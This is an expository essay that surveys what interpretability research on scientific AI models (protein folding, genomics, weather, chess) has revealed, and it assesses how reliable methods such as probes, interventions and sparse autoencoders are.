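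Some subjects may have no short formula, but researchers can still inspect a network if it is small enough. Neuroscientists have tried this for V4, a middle stage of visual processing in the brain whose neurons respond to images in complicated ways. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, noted that networks could predict these responses but used hundreds of filters, or pattern detectors. This made it hard to describe any one neuron, so they used compressed networks.

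Benjamin Cowley, Patricia Stan, Jonathan Pillow and Matthew Smith took this much further in a study first released in 2023. They recorded V4 neurons in macaque monkeys and trained an ensemble of large networks, whose predictions they combined. The ensemble predicted the neurons' responses about 50% more accurately than the models neuroscientists commonly used, which relied on networks trained for other visual tasks. The researchers then compressed the ensemble into models of individual neurons that had about 5,000 times fewer parameters and were about as accurate.

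Pion-Tonachini and colleagues want AI models to yield hypotheses that scientists can test like any others, and the compact models in this study did. The researchers used them to design images that should excite a particular neuron strongly, and adversarial images, in which slight changes should alter its response a lot. They showed these images to the monkeys, and the neurons' preferences matched the models' predictions. This is a stronger test than accuracy on more photographs, because the researchers used the models themselves to find images that would expose the models' mistakes.

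The compact models also used much the same filters in their early layers and differed mainly in how they combined them later. The shared filters may reflect how V4 works, but all the compact models were copies of parts of the same ensemble and may have inherited some of the similarity from it. The researchers traced the steps by which one of the models detected dots.

The researchers chose to make the models small, so the models' size is weak evidence of how the ensemble worked. But such small models were about as accurate as the ensemble, which is strong evidence for reading 2. The main reason to copy the ensemble instead of fitting small models to the recordings is that a monkey can look at only a limited number of images in a session, whereas the ensemble can predict responses to any number.

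### Choices with one to four units

In a 2025 paper in Nature, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained small networks directly instead of starting from a large one. They used recurrent networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six tasks with rewards. These networks often predicted better than classical psychological models and as well as larger networks.

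In a typical classical model, an animal keeps an estimate V of how good each option is. After choosing an option and receiving a reward R, it updates the estimate to

V + α(R − V),

where α is its learning rate. If V is 0.5, R is 1 and α is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.6. Psychologists often add further rules by hand when this one does not fit, for example a tendency to repeat the last choice.

A network with one unit stores its entire memory in a single number. Researchers can plot how much that number changes after each combination of choice and reward, depending on its current value. The classical rule gives a straight line, because the change, α(R − V), falls steadily as V rises. If the network's plot is curved, the animal's learning rate seems to depend on what it already prefers, and a psychologist can use the curve to revise the rule.

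The tiny networks were fitted directly to the choices, so they are not evidence that larger networks contain them. They do support reading 2, since adding more units did not improve the predictions. Their memory is small, but they still have many parameters. A one-unit network of the common gated type with three inputs has at least 15, not counting those that turn its memory into a choice, while a basic classical model needs only two or three. The classical rule is also easier to extend. If an animal that has learned to choose between two levers is given a third, the rule can predict what will happen by adding another V, but a network trained on two levers has no way to represent the third.

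## What has been learned from large scientific models in use

The models that scientists rely on most are far larger than networks with one to four units, and their designers built them to predict rather than explain. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, Pangu-Weather forecasts the weather, and AlphaZero plays chess better than any person. Researchers who look inside such a model have no known correct answer to check their findings against. They can recognize facts that scientists already knew, but anything else they find is a hypothesis until someone tests it on real proteins, patients or storms.

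### Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain usually folds into the shape with the lowest free energy. In principle, then, a single function that calculates the energy of any shape could predict the shape of every protein. Programs such as Rosetta use a hand-designed approximation of this function, but they have to search for the minimum among an astronomical number of possible shapes.

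AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, also receives an alignment, a list of related proteins from other species. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other. Residues that change together across species, a pattern called coevolution, are therefore probably close together. AlphaFold is much less accurate without the alignment, which suggests that it depends more on evolutionary data than on physics.

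Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that it has learned some of both. On their account, the alignment brings AlphaFold close to the right shape, and a learned energy function guides it the rest of the way. To test this, they removed the alignment and gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence with a candidate structure, or decoy. They scored each decoy by

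pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

The first two factors are AlphaFold's own confidence estimates. The third is the similarity between the decoy and the structure AlphaFold returned, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. They ran the test on 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with the decoys' true quality | Similarity of the top-ranked decoy to the true structure |
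|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold without an alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Given only the sequence, AlphaFold predicted structures with an average similarity of 0.408 to the true ones. So it could pick out a good structure that it could not find by itself. It also beat every other ranking method on proteins from CASP14, a 2020 prediction contest, so memory of particular structures is an unlikely explanation. When Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of AlphaFold to propose structures and another to score them, the predictions made without an alignment improved substantially for 50 of 123 proteins.

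Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, however, for any function that has its optimum near the true structure and generally tracks how likely a shape is, and say they do not mean a literal free energy. A function that captured the statistics of what real proteins look like would also qualify. They measured AlphaFold's outputs and did not locate the function inside the network or write it down. Rosetta's function is a sum of terms with physical meanings, while AlphaFold's is spread over about 93 million parameters. According to the essay in The Transmitter, AlphaFold offers no explanatory model that a person could reason from, and this result does not supply one.

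The best evidence from outside the model comes from protein design. In 2025 Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues described BindCraft, which runs AlphaFold in reverse to find sequences for new proteins that should attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, 10% to 100% of the designs worked, depending on the target. These proteins had no natural relatives, so AlphaFold could not have relied on an alignment of related sequences. Its score therefore reflects something real about proteins, but nobody has extracted a new statement about folding from it.

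### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Newer "co-folding" models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict a protein's structure together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule that attaches to it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of them on changes that should push the ligand out. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that holds the negatively charged molecule ATP partly by means of positively charged residues. They altered the 11 residues nearest to the ATP in three ways:

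- They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP.
- They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each with a residue of very different size and polarity.

The models mostly left the ATP in or near its original place, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four models behaved the same way with MEK1, which was not. Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among its confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly before the changes and between 42% and 52% still placed it there afterwards, a much smaller drop than one would expect.

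To find out what should have happened, the team simulated the motion of the atoms with a standard physical model and estimated how often the ligand stays bound. They did the same for another enzyme that binds glucose, adding methyl groups to the glucose one at a time. Methyl groups take up space and prevent the glucose from forming some of its bonds.

| System | Share of time bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% |
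| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar residues | 0% |
| Glucose, unaltered | 91% |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 6% |

Leaving ATP in the glycine pocket is therefore not clearly a mistake, but leaving it in the other two altered pockets is. In the glucose test, Masters and colleagues credit one model, Chai-1, with responding as expected because it moved the glucose out after a single methyl group was added. But they estimate from the simulations that the glucose should still have been bound most of the time. Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so these judgments are based on the simulations and general chemistry.

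Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. A search for relatives of the altered protein probably finds the same proteins as before, so most models receive almost the same alignment. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also found that the accuracy of these methods closely tracks each case's similarity to their training data. These results mean that a good predictor of binding can fail to respond to the forces that cause binding. They do not directly refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested an older model on a different task, without the alignment.

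### Charge and distance inside folding models

Folding models use some physical variables. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal states of ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (an open copy of AlphaFold 2). They studied two common shapes, the helix and the hairpin. In a hairpin, the chain doubles back so that two strands lie side by side.

Researchers studying models that predict protein structure first copied a model's internal states for a protein with one of two shapes into the matching region of a protein with the other. In about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts, the predicted structure switched to the copied shape. Each model has one set of numbers for single residues and another for pairs of residues, and updates both through about 48 blocks in sequence. Copying the single-residue numbers worked only in the early blocks, while copying the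 pair numbers worked mainly from about block 25. So the models move information about each residue into the pair numbers early on, then use the pair numbers to compute the geometry.

Lu and colleagues then found a direction in the single-residue numbers that separates positively charged residues from negatively charged ones. When they shifted the numbers for two neighbouring helices in opposite directions along it, as if giving the helices opposite charges, hairpins formed in all three models. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin in the same direction, as if giving them the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) apart. In the late blocks, a weighted sum of the pair numbers predicted the distance between residues with an R² of about 0.9, and changing the distance encoded in those numbers also produced hairpins.

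This is some of the best evidence for reading 4 in any scientific model, because the team changed physical variables inside the network and the structure changed as physics predicts. It is a rediscovery, because chemists already knew that opposite charges stabilize hairpins. The models' predictions also follow this physics unevenly. Masters and colleagues replaced the negative part of ATP with groups carrying three positive charges, which the positive pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule only partly out of the pocket, and the other two models hardly moved it.

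In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) followed the distances through OpenFold layer by layer. By layer 9 of 48, the distances they read out were good enough to reconstruct the overall fold. Accuracy rose until about layer 18, stayed flat until about layer 33 and then rose again. This fits Roney and Ovchinnikov's idea of a rough search followed by refinement, but it fits equally well with the rival view that AlphaFold recognizes a familiar fold and makes small corrections. The study covered only proteins that OpenFold predicts well.

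Khire and colleagues also checked whether the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Violations fell in two episodes instead of steadily. But when the team shuffled the errors among pairs of similar distance, the violations rose and fell in much the same way. They conclude that it is unclear whether the network is correcting its geometry or only becoming more accurate.

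### A library of paired motifs

Protein language models do not take an alignment of related sequences as input. ESM-2, the model on which ESMFold is built, was trained only to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, yet ESMFold can often predict a structure from a single sequence. Some researchers wondered whether ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) compared this idea with two others: that ESM-2 stores a separate statistical model for each protein family, or that it stores a library of short motifs that tend to touch each other in the folded protein.

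Predictions for shortened proteins are evidence against the idea that protein-structure models have learned the physics of folding. Cells sometimes make a version of a protein that lacks a section, and one version of human myoglobin lacks two helices. Their absence exposes residues that avoid water, so the rest of the protein probably cannot keep its shape. Yet ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and OmegaFold all predicted almost exactly the shape that this part has in the complete protein, to within about one ångström. They made similar predictions for many of the 18 shortened proteins in the study. These predictions are probably wrong, but nobody has measured the proteins' true shapes.

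To see what ESM-2 had stored, Zhang and colleagues changed each residue i to each amino acid a, and recorded how the model's score f for each amino acid b at every position j changed:

J(i, a, j, b) = f(x with residue i changed to a)(j, b) − f(x)(j, b).

A large value means the model links positions i and j. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest long-range links were real contacts. A standard coevolution model, fitted separately to each protein's alignment, reached 67%.

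They then hid everything except two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein, and gradually uncovered more of the chain. For segments fairly close together along the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts once they had uncovered about 16 more residues on the outer side of each segment. Uncovering residues at random places was about a third as effective. The predicted contact often appeared suddenly. In a starch-binding protein called SusD, it was absent with 13 extra residues on each side and fully present with 14. Such a jump would be expected if the model has to recognize a pair of motifs, although Zhang and colleagues say it may also store some complete folds.

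A rough count of parameters supports them. Suppose there are 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 residues, and that each pair of positions needs a table of 20 × 20 amino acids. Counting each pair once, a table for every pair would take about 260 billion numbers. Storing only about four contacts per residue would take about 4 billion, which is close to the size at which ESM-2 stops improving much, around 3 billion parameters. Motifs that several families share would reduce the number needed further.

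This is local structure, in the 2021 paper's terms. ESM-2 seems to contain many small sub-models that apply wherever their motifs occur. Together, these sub-models are compact compared with all known protein sequences, but very different from a single energy function. Biologists had used coevolution to predict contacts long before ESM-2, so they learned more from the study about the model than about proteins.

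### Labelled features in protein models

Other researchers have looked for individual concepts in these models. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention weights in protein models link residues that are close together in space, compared with 1.3% by chance. It cautions that this does not prove the models use structure to make their predictions.

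Sparse autoencoders give a finer breakdown. They rewrite a network's internal state x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant and only a few of the feature values fᵢ are above zero at once. The method is not always reliable, but proteins allow an unusual check, because biologists have labelled the parts of many proteins in public databases.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied it to the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 320 units per layer, and obtained about 10,000 features per layer. They compared these with 433 biological concepts from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the original units. The proportions are closer, at about 25% of the features and 14% of the units, because there are 32 times as many features as units. A copy of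 ESM-2 with shuffled weights provides better evidence that the model learned biological concepts. Features from that copy matched none of the concepts, only individual amino acids, so the more complex patterns must have come from training.

Simon and Zou also tested a few of the model's features to see whether it uses them to make predictions. In collagen-like proteins, every third residue is glycine. Increasing the activation of a feature for this pattern at one glycine made the model predict glycine three places later, while doing the same with a feature for glycine in general did not. This supports reading 4 for one simple pattern.

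Some features responded to proteins that lacked the expected label in Swiss-Prot. One marked a motif called a Nudix box in a protein, and another database, InterPro, confirmed the motif was there, so it was already known to biology and was just missing from Swiss-Prot. Another feature suggested the locations of binding sites that no database had recorded. These would be new findings, but Simon and Zou say the sites still need validation.

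Later studies have proposed more hypotheses than they have tested. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that ESM-2 combines general features with features specific to particular protein families. They recovered known causes of heat stability and of a protein's location in the cell, and offered the unexplained predictive features as hypotheses. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* also recovered known stabilizing factors, in this case for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and identified further residues that might stabilize them. A biochemist could test this by changing one of those residues and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

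Labelling a model's features has become easy to automate. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a protein model with six billion parameters, and GPT-5 wrote a biological description of each feature. But a description does not establish a finding, and Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) say in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* that it is still hard to identify, at scale, which features are reliable enough to label proteins. They propose checking each feature against more than 20 sources of annotation and against the shapes of the proteins.

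### Genomes and an Alzheimer's biomarker

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a language model for DNA. According to *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), Evo 2's sparse features correlate with exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps or cuts out when it makes a protein) and with short motifs where gene-controlling proteins attach. Evo 2's developers also used such features to mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. Another feature responded both to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as an immune record, so the model had learned a connection between the two. These results support reading 3, but they are rediscoveries of things biologists already knew.

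In a 2026 report, the interpretability company Goodfire makes a stronger claim about Pleiades, a model trained by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from the short pieces of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. According to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, it has seven billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of DNA data. The data included methylation, chemical marks on DNA that differ between cell types and so help to show where a piece came from. Goodfire found that the model relied mostly on patterns in the length of the DNA pieces to detect the disease.

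Goodfire then built a simple classifier from this finding and tested it on an independent group of patients. It reports that the classifier generalized better than the biomarker classes in earlier literature. The classifier is close to the readable surrogate model that Pion-Tonachini and colleagues hoped for. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the finding the first major one in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that engineers can adapt to many tasks.

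Doctors and researchers already used the lengths of DNA pieces in blood for prenatal testing and in research on cancer detection. The link with Alzheimer's disease is new, but it is a statistical association, and the classifier does not explain why the disease would change the lengths.

The way clinics handle blood could also produce such a link. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release longer pieces of DNA. DNA fragment length would then distinguish patients from healthy people if clinics handled the two groups' samples differently. Testing on an independent group makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since that group could have the same problem. Goodfire's *Customer Story* about the project lists its difficulties, including small datasets, confounders and doubt about which signals would generalize. The evidence so far comes from the two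 companies, and no outside group has reported a replication.

### Weather

AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather. They take the current state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Meteorologists know the equations of motion for air, so they can check whether a model responds to a disturbance as the atmosphere would.

Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this in 2024 with Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. They began with average conditions, which never occur on any real day, and added one local disturbance at a time:

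- Steady heating in the tropics produced the winds and pressures that theory predicts near the source, and waves that spread towards higher latitudes.
- A disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into storms with realistic fronts.
- After a change to the pressure pattern alone, the winds adjusted to balance it within about six hours.
- A weak low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane only if it was deep enough at the start, and not if the air was dry.

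The starting states were unlike anything in the training data, so this is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than a catalogue of past weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam chose experiments with known results, which the model reproduced. They suggest that scientists could use it to test ideas quickly before running physical simulations that need a lot of computing.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather with much smaller disturbances and found that it does not reproduce the very fast initial growth of tiny errors seen in physical models. That growth is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead, so if Pangu-Weather were right, people could forecast the weather indefinitely. With errors as large as those in real measurements, it behaved much more like a physical model, presumably because it was trained to forecast from ordinary, imperfect measurements.

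A 2025 study by Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly. They trained versions of another model, FourCastNet, without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. The average accuracy of these versions on global weather was about the same as the ordinary one's, but they could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin in the training data, the model could forecast them there with some skill. This suggests that it could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins, but could not infer strong storms from weaker ones.

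The same year, Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer, Jakob Zscheischler and Sebastian Engelke compared leading AI models with the European weather centre's main physical model on events that broke the records in the training data. The physical model did better. The AI models tended to predict temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors were larger when an event broke the record by more. These errors are a milder form of the random forest's failure on large rectangles.

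Few researchers have looked inside weather models. In 2025 Theodore MacMillan and Nicholas Ouellette applied sparse autoencoders to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecaster. They found features for tropical cyclones, sea ice and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), all of which meteorologists already had names for. Changing the cyclone feature altered developing hurricanes in GraphCast's forecasts in physically sensible ways.

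Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, describes how such work might lead to new discoveries. Scientists would find out which data a forecaster relies on, compare this with what they already believe, and investigate where the two disagree. He gives the example of a hypothetical network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina. It relies mainly on rising temperatures in the last two days, and less on air pressure and moisture, which matches known warning signs. The example assumes that the network has learned causes, which the record-breaking cases give reason to doubt.

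### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess is not a science, but it offers a good test of whether people can learn something new from a model. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, so any idea it has beyond the rules did not come from people. In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract such ideas and teach them to four grandmasters. Their method has four steps:

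1. Find positions where AlphaZero considers two lines of play and prefers one. Search for a direction in its internal states that is consistently higher along the preferred line. This direction is a candidate concept.
2. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on a few positions that show the concept. Keep the concept only if the weaker version then plays better moves in other positions of the same kind.
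3. Keep only concepts that fit AlphaZero's own games better than games by human experts.
4. Turn the remaining concepts into puzzles. The grandmasters solve some, study AlphaZero's answers to them, and then solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

Step 2 rejects directions that separate good lines from bad ones but are no use for teaching. Most feature studies do not check for this. Step 3 makes it less likely that the concept is already in chess books.

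All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones, though by very different amounts. This is weak evidence, because if each score had been as likely to fall as to rise, all four would have risen by chance one time in 16. All four also went through the same stages, with no comparison group, so they may have improved through practice, or by getting used to AlphaZero's style in general, without learning the particular concepts. A second group that studied strong moves unrelated to those concepts would help separate these explanations.

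The concepts also have no agreed description in words. A grandmaster has to infer each one from examples, so two players could form different ideas and both score better. Still, this case goes further than most of the protein work, because people used what the researchers extracted and did better on new positions.

### Which cases led to something new

In the table, a "new statement" is a falsifiable claim about the subject itself, such as proteins or chess, that specialists did not already accept.

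| Model | What researchers found | New, testable statement? | Test outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A score that ranks candidate structures | No | New proteins designed with AlphaFold worked in laboratories |
| ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 | Use of charge and distance | No | None; it agrees with known chemistry |
| ESM-2 | Stored pairs of motifs | No | Predicted contacts matched known structures |
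| ESM-2, sparse features | Missing labels and possible binding sites | Yes, for the binding sites | Another database confirmed some labels; none for the binding sites |
| Nanobody model | Residues that may improve heat stability | Yes | None reported |
| Evo 2 | Features for parts of genes and viral DNA | No | Features matched existing labels |
| Pleiades | DNA lengths as a sign of Alzheimer's disease | Yes | Independent group of patients, tested by the companies |
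| Pangu-Weather | Realistic responses to large disturbances | No | Responses matched established theory |
| GraphCast | Features for cyclones, sea ice and moist air | No | None; meteorologists already knew these patterns |
| AlphaZero | Concepts absent from human games | Yes, as puzzles but not in words | Four grandmasters, with no comparison group |

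## What the extraction methods can and cannot establish

The main extraction methods for large scientific models are probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders. When researchers have no known answer to check a finding against, their confidence in it has to come from how well the method works elsewhere. Other researchers have therefore tested the methods themselves, often on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

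### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected a network's output. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel of a photograph would change the output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues proposed two checks for such maps. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, working backwards from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. If a map depends on what a network has learned, randomizing the weights or shuffling the labels should make it look very different.

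Maps based on plain gradients changed when the researchers randomized the network's upper layers, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed and still showed a clear outline of the object. An edge detector, a simple program with no trained network, produced similar pictures. A sharp outline of a tumour in a guided backpropagation map is therefore no evidence that the network recognized the tumour.

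Even a map that passes these checks describes only the network. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives the example of a network that identifies eagles by the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. An accurate map of that network would highlight the background, which would help an engineer fix the network but wouldn't teach a zoologist anything about eagles.

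*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well a model fits the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the model. A scientist needs both. The paper also describes a test in which eleven participants saw explanations from an accurate network and from a copy with partly randomized weights, and had to say which network would do better on new examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only one of the four explanation methods helped them do better than guessing. That method scores groups of neighbouring pixels as well as single ones. The sample was small, but the other three methods did not help with the fairly easy task of telling a good network from a damaged one.

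### Probes and interventions

A successful probe can mislead because the probe, rather than the model, may have learned the quantity. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random label and training probes to predict the labels from a language model's internal states. The model could not have learned these labels, so any success was due to the probe. A probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy, but it also got about 93% of the random labels right. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, did equally well on parts of speech but got only about 71% of the random labels right. Its success on parts of speech is therefore much better evidence of what the model learned.

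Another control is to probe an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* points out that the first, nonlinear probes of the Othello network recovered over 98% of the squares from the trained network but failed on a randomly initialized one. Training must therefore have made the board easier for probes to recover.

The network may still not use the information a probe finds. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still detect the property in the networks well above chance. This is expected, because the input contains the property and nothing in the training removes it.

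Interventions directly test whether a network uses the information it encodes. In the Othello study, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited the encoded board into positions that cannot arise in a legal game. The network's predicted moves still followed the edited board, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorized common sequences of moves.

But interventions can mislead too. Suppose a network turns an input x into an output y through three hidden units:

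a = x, b = 0, c = x, with y = 2b + c.

In a network whose output is 2b + c, unit a contains x but has no connection to the output. Unit b is connected but always zero, so the output normally depends only on c, which also contains x. A researcher who doesn't know this might guess that an equal mixture of a and b carries x, and test the guess by replacing the mixture's value for x = 3 with its value for x = 7. This adds 2 to both units, so a becomes 5 and b becomes 2. The output is then 2·2 + 3 = 7, as the guess predicts, although the network normally uses neither unit. Deleting a and b would expose the mistake, because the output would not change.

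In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues described this problem and found examples of it in real language models. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). The explanation may be enough for an engineer who only wants control, but it would give the wrong answer to a scientist who wants to know which variable the network relies on.

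### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards of evidence single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, and the paper applies the same idea to explanations. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to go through every possible explanation.

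One of the two usual ways to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its units do. The XOR network had 85 circuits that got every answer right. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

Other methods begin with an algorithm and search for the units that carry it out. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 sets of units that passed every intervention, including at least one set for each algorithm.

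Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so a proposed gate has to be right only four times. Many of the explanations may also differ in ways nobody would care about. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. This suggests that fewer explanations would fit a model that predicts many things, like the nuclear network with its ten properties. But in a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still had 3,209 circuits that worked.

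Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique, since physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the same motions with different quantities. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can translate one version into the other, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the thousands of circuits.

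### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem with explanations based on interventions. The standard test has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm and one of its intermediate variables.
2. Run the network on two inputs, and use a reversible function, the alignment map, to convert each internal state into new coordinates in which the variable has its own place.
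3. Copy the variable from one run to the other, and convert the result back into an internal state.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether its output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Researchers usually require the alignment map to be linear, but the definition does not. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map without this limit can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every output is reachable from some internal state.

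The proof assumes that every input leaves a different internal state, so the state identifies the input. A flexible enough map can then compute the algorithm's variables by itself, much as a lookup table could. In the reverse direction, it can choose an internal state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map then contains the algorithm, the match isn't evidence that the network does.

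Experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the maps were flexible, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of the interventions. The smallest models in the Pythia family also matched it, although they can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps avoid the problem, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

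*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model using a variable that it represents non-linearly, so the restriction to linear maps may matter little in such models. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have representations that no linear map can capture.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) considers a different restriction, requiring each concept to have its own block of coordinates and changes to the block to correspond to changes in the concept.

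Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of the map therefore reflects something that training put into the network. One practical remedy would be to report how well maps of each complexity do on the trained network and on a random one, and to count only the difference as evidence.

### How reliable sparse autoencoders are

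A sparse autoencoder also starts from random weights, so two training runs can produce different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared such runs for several language models. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent than the newer type that many researchers prefer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's internal states, but not a list of the features the network truly uses.

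Several dictionaries may rewrite the internal states equally well, which would explain this. One might have separate features for apples and pears, and another for red fruit and green fruit. Neither would be wrong, but finding "red fruit" in one run would not show that it is a unit of the network's own computation.

In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They had another language model describe each feature and scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The scores were similar for random and trained networks. One reason is that even a random network represents different words differently, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned. By contrast, Simon and Zou's protein features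 did much better than features from a network with shuffled weights.

Simple methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders when researchers already know what they want to find. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared the two on 113 classification datasets, including cases with little data, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' sparse features had no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers built on the network's full internal state. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results that year and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

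The best evidence for these methods comes from searches for things nobody has labelled yet. In 2025, Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses about what in a text predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. Their program picks the features that best predict the outcome, has a language model describe each one in words, and tests the descriptions as hypotheses on new data. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the methods they compared it with. The test uses only the descriptions and the new data, so the hypotheses can hold even if the features are not the network's own.

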